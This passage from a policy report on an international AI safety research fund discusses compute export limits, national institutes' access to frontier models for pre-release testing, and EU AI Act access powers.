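Computing time needs even more careful separation. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese users' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A grant of computing time to a team in Beijing could therefore breach American rules even if a Japanese data centre supplied it. China would have to provide computing for its own researchers, or the fund would have to give them only cash.

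### Access to American models

A fund of nine states could raise $40 million and still be unable to test the newest models. Britain had this problem at the start of September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without a pre-release test by UK AISI and told the British that no organisation outside the United States had access. The White House then asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold other new models until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* attributes this to Politico's reporting. A senior American official called such withholding standing policy for every new frontier model, although the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

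The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain already has the best-funded government body that regularly tests these models, so a larger budget would not have protected it.

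The American institute is in a much stronger position. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give it models with weakened safeguards so that it can see what the models could do if misused, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. An international fund would have trouble getting the same access even if the United States were a member.

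How much this limits the fund depends on the research.

| Research | Access it needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, test methods, and experiments on models that anyone can download | Public files | Nobody, once the files are out |
| Tests of released commercial models | An ordinary paid account | The company |
| Tests before release or with safeguards removed | A special agreement | The company or the American government |

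The first two rows probably contain enough work for a $40 million fund, since the Alignment Project received far more good applications than it could support. Limiting the third row to, say, a fifth of the budget would protect the fund if the US government changed its policy again. Teams funded in that category should name a second model to study if they lose access to the first.

National institutes could run the restricted tests and share what they can. Canada's institute recommends, in a paper summarised by UK AISI, that evaluators publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous material, such as data on biological weapons. The fund's researchers could then improve the methods without access to the model, but they could not repeat the test and would have to trust the institute's account of the results.

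Members can also use their own laws to get access to models. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, which could help researchers in Germany and France if the Commission chose to involve them. The power covers only models on the European market, so a company could keep a model from European evaluators by not releasing it there.
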